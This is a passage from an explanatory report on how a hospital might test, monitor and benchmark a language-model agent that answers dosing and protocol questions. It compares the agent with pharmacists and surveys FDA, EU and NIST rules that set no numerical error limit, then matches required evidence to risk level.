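A test result applies only to the version of the agent and the set of documents tested. A new model, a different search setting or a reorganised archive could change the error rate. A vendor can also replace the underlying model without the hospital doing anything. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has asked how medical device makers could detect and respond to such updates, for example through contracts and technical controls, according to a summary by the law firm Covington, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

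The hospital should test the whole system each time. Wang, Cheng and Chang (2026), in *From Documents to Decisions*, point out that tests of the model alone can miss faults that arise between the data and the search. A new model might summarise better than the old one but write search queries that miss the current protocol.

The hospital can run the full test after any change to the model or the search tool, since running it after every document edit would be too expensive. When a protocol changes, the hospital can rerun the questions that depend on it, along with a few that don't. It also has to update the answer key. If the hospital lowers the starting dose to 4 mg and the key still gives 5 mg, the test will mark 4 mg wrong and 5 mg right.

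Staff may also start asking different questions, so the hospital needs to audit real answers regularly even when the system hasn't changed. The FDA is considering similar monitoring for generative AI devices, including periodic retesting and clinician review of sampled outputs, according to Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026).

### Comparing the agent with current practice

An agent with a 1.4% error rate could be an improvement, because people make mistakes too. The CORA agent on its own outscored physicians on dermatology questions, and people who screen medical research make errors 6% to 20% of the time. Agents therefore don't need to be perfect, but these results don't measure how often a hospital's pharmacists give a wrong dose in ordinary work.

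The hospital can find out by giving the same questions to pharmacists with their usual reference books and software. Experts then grade all the answers without knowing which came from the agent. This takes a large sample when errors are rare. Suppose the pharmacists' true error rate is 2% and the agent's is 1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

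(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.99) / (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,300 answers.

Using the same questions for both groups can reduce this number, as in the study of 213 prescriptions, where only the results that differed counted.

An agent and a pharmacist with the same error rate can cause different amounts of harm. A pharmacist who misremembers a dose may affect one patient, while an agent that relies on a superseded protocol can give the same wrong dose to everyone who asks. But once the hospital finds the agent's error, it can fix the error for everyone at once.

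The comparison also has to reflect what people would actually do without the agent. At noon they might call a specialist pharmacist, but at three in the morning a tired junior doctor might search the shared drive and open the same outdated protocol. An agent could be good enough to replace that search but not the pharmacist.

### What the rules require

None of the main official texts sets a maximum error rate for a language model's answers. The table gives each text's status as of late 2026.

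| Text | Status | What it requires or recommends | Numerical error limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA credibility framework for AI in drug decisions | Draft since January 2025, non-binding | Evidence that a model is credible for one defined use | None, but stricter criteria for riskier uses |
| FDA guidance on clinical decision support | Final, January 2026, non-binding | Clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation | None |
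| FDA paper on generative AI devices | For discussion only, August 2026 | Nothing yet | None |
| EU manufacturing rules, Annex 22 | Draft, under revision | No language models in critical manufacturing uses | None for language models |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Law, with high-risk duties postponed to 2027 and 2028 | Effective human oversight of high-risk systems | None |
| NIST generative AI profile | Voluntary, July 2024 | Testing and monitoring for false content | None |

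The credibility framework covers AI that produces evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. In FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), the agency recommends seven steps to sponsors, the companies responsible for a drug:

1. Define the question the model will help answer.
2. Define the model's role and what other evidence will bear on the question.
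3. Assess the risk.
4. Plan how to establish that the output is credible.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for this use.

The risk in step 3 combines the model's influence on the decision with the consequences of a wrong decision. In one FDA example, a model alone decides which trial participants can go home after taking a drug with a life-threatening side effect. Influence and consequences are both high, so the risk is high. In another example, a model checks the fill volume in vials of an injectable drug, but the manufacturer also measures a sample from each batch. A wrong volume would still have serious consequences, but the separate measurement lowers the model's influence, so the risk is medium.

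A sponsor would agree the performance criteria with the FDA case by case. The framework doesn't cover drug discovery, and it doesn't cover tasks such as drafting a submission if they don't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results. Covington still described the framework as a draft on 24 August 2026.

The guidance on decision support matters more to a hospital agent. In 2016, Congress excluded certain decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device, as the FDA explains. To qualify, software must meet four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information, and it must support a health professional's decisions. The fourth is that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation and so doesn't have to rely primarily on the recommendation itself, according to Covington's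 *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

The FDA issued the current version of its guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), on 29 January, replacing one from three weeks earlier. It more explicitly permits software to give a single recommendation instead of a list of options, according to Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*. When the FDA judges whether a professional can review the basis for a recommendation, it will also consider how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is, the National Law Review reports. The software or its labelling should state the intended use, patient population and required inputs, and explain in plain language how the developer validated the software, according to the law firm Frier Levitt.

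The hospital agent's answer, "10 mg, per hospital protocol", comes with a link, so the doctor can review the basis for it. This meets the criterion, which requires only that review be possible. The doctor may still not open the link, and the document may be out of date.

Software that falls outside the exclusion may be a medical device, and the rules for devices that use generative AI are still at an early stage. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, with comments open until 19 October. The FDA's page for the paper states that it is neither draft nor final guidance. The paper groups software by what it does, from giving information to acting on its own, and by the consequences of relying on a wrong output. Developers might first test a device's clinical knowledge and safety behaviour, much as examiners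 test physicians, and then confirm its performance in realistic clinical conditions. Covington notes that the paper doesn't specify how much evidence each level of risk would need. Devices for patients may need tighter controls because patients are less likely to recognise an error, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

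Formal guidance could take years. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance documents followed years later. According to *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026), turnover among the agency's leaders has added to the uncertainty. Under an executive order, federal agencies now use "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", so readers looking for updates may see both terms on the FDA's pages during the change (FDA, 2026).

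European regulators proposed stricter rules for medicine manufacturing in July 2025, when they published Annex 22, a draft addition to the EU's good manufacturing practice (GMP) rules. The draft from PIC/S, an international group of medicines inspectors, covers only models that stay fixed during use and give identical outputs for identical inputs. Under the draft, generative AI and language models "should not be used in critical GMP applications". The models it does cover should perform at least as well as the process they replace.

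That ban may not last. The European Medicines Agency was reassessing it and scheduled a workshop for 30 June and 1 July 2026 (GMP Publishing, *Annex 22*). The agency received about 1,300 comments (EMA, 2026), and many commenters wanted rules based on risk instead of a ban on particular technologies (GMP Publishing, *European GMP Regulations*). It expects to publish the final text by the end of 2026 (EMA, 2026).

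Even if the ban were lifted, language models would have difficulty meeting the draft's other requirements. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, gives three examples. A manufacturer must prove that its test data were not in the training data, but it usually doesn't know what data a commercial language model was trained on. The model's explanations may be rationalisations produced after the output. Its probabilities measure how likely the text is rather than how likely it is to be true, so a calibrated confidence threshold is difficult to set.

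Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to systems in any industry that the Act classes as high-risk. Software that assesses people's creditworthiness is in this category, but a general document assistant often isn't. Providers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, override them and stop them. The article also mentions automation bias. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

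The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls confidently stated false content "confabulation". In its voluntary generative AI profile of July 2024, NIST advises organisations to verify the sources and citations in a system's output, before release and during use, and not to judge performance from narrow or anecdotal tests. A hospital that follows this advice would still have to choose its own error limit.

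### Matching the evidence to the use

The rules don't set a numerical limit on errors, so organisations have to set their own based on how they will use the output. The FDA's two factors, the model's influence on the decision and the consequences of an error, are a practical starting point for any organisation, even where the FDA has no role.

| Use | Most important error | Evidence needed before release |
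|---|---|---|
| Literature lookup | A missed or misattributed study | Working links, a claim check, and a test of how many known key papers the agent finds |
| Draft for an expert | An error the expert accepts | An acceptance test of the text after the expert has edited it |
| Patient-specific advice | A wrong dose or a missed contraindication | Hundreds of separate cases with no severe error, and software that blocks any dose not in the approved database |
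| Regulatory submission | A false statement about safety, effectiveness or quality | A link from every claim to the study data, and a credibility plan if the model produced any of the evidence |
| Financial decision | A wrong figure or a superseded rule | Recalculation of every figure, a check that each rule is in force, and approval by a named person |

Human review lowers the model's influence only if it adds separate evidence. In the FDA's vial example, that evidence is the manufacturer's own measurement of the volume. A pharmacist adds separate evidence by looking up the dose in the current protocol, but not by reading the agent's draft and finding it plausible. The experiments on automation bias suggest that a plausibility review would miss many errors. The hospital should therefore hesitate to classify a use as low-risk just because a person signs off each answer.

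Literature lookup seems the safest use, but it can easily become patient-specific advice. A doctor might ask, "What is the starting dose of drug X for a patient with reduced kidney function?", which sounds like a request for information, and then prescribe the dose in the answer. A hospital that approves its agent only for lookup should check the question log to see whether staff are using it for anything else, and could have software send any question about a dose to the stricter process.

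A company may also find it hard to argue that drafting a regulatory submission is an administrative task. An agent that only tidies the wording has little influence on the regulator's decision, but one that condenses a trial's results and drops the phrase "in patients with normal kidneys" changes what the evidence appears to show.

Shoeibi, DeGange and colleagues at EY, an accounting and consulting firm, write in *Managing hallucination risk in LLM deployments at the EY organization* that even small inaccuracies in tax, audit and advisory work can have serious financial or regulatory consequences. They match each type of error to specific controls, such as keeping dated versions of every rule and using calculators or database queries for figures.

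They also warn that human verification doesn't scale to a whole enterprise, although they include human review among their controls. Automated checks help by reducing how much people have to read. In the invented calculation, pharmacists reviewed 135 claims instead of 1,000. This is safe only for the kinds of error the checks can detect. A firm could therefore rely on checks alone for an internal market summary but have a tax specialist read every claim in advice to a client.

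At a residual error rate of 2.8%, the hospital could reasonably use its agent to find papers and protocols for staff who will read them, but it shouldn't let doctors prescribe from the agent's answers. Looking up each protocol's current version would remove much of the known problem. The hospital would still need to repeat the acceptance test, because until then it can only guess how many errors the lookup catches.
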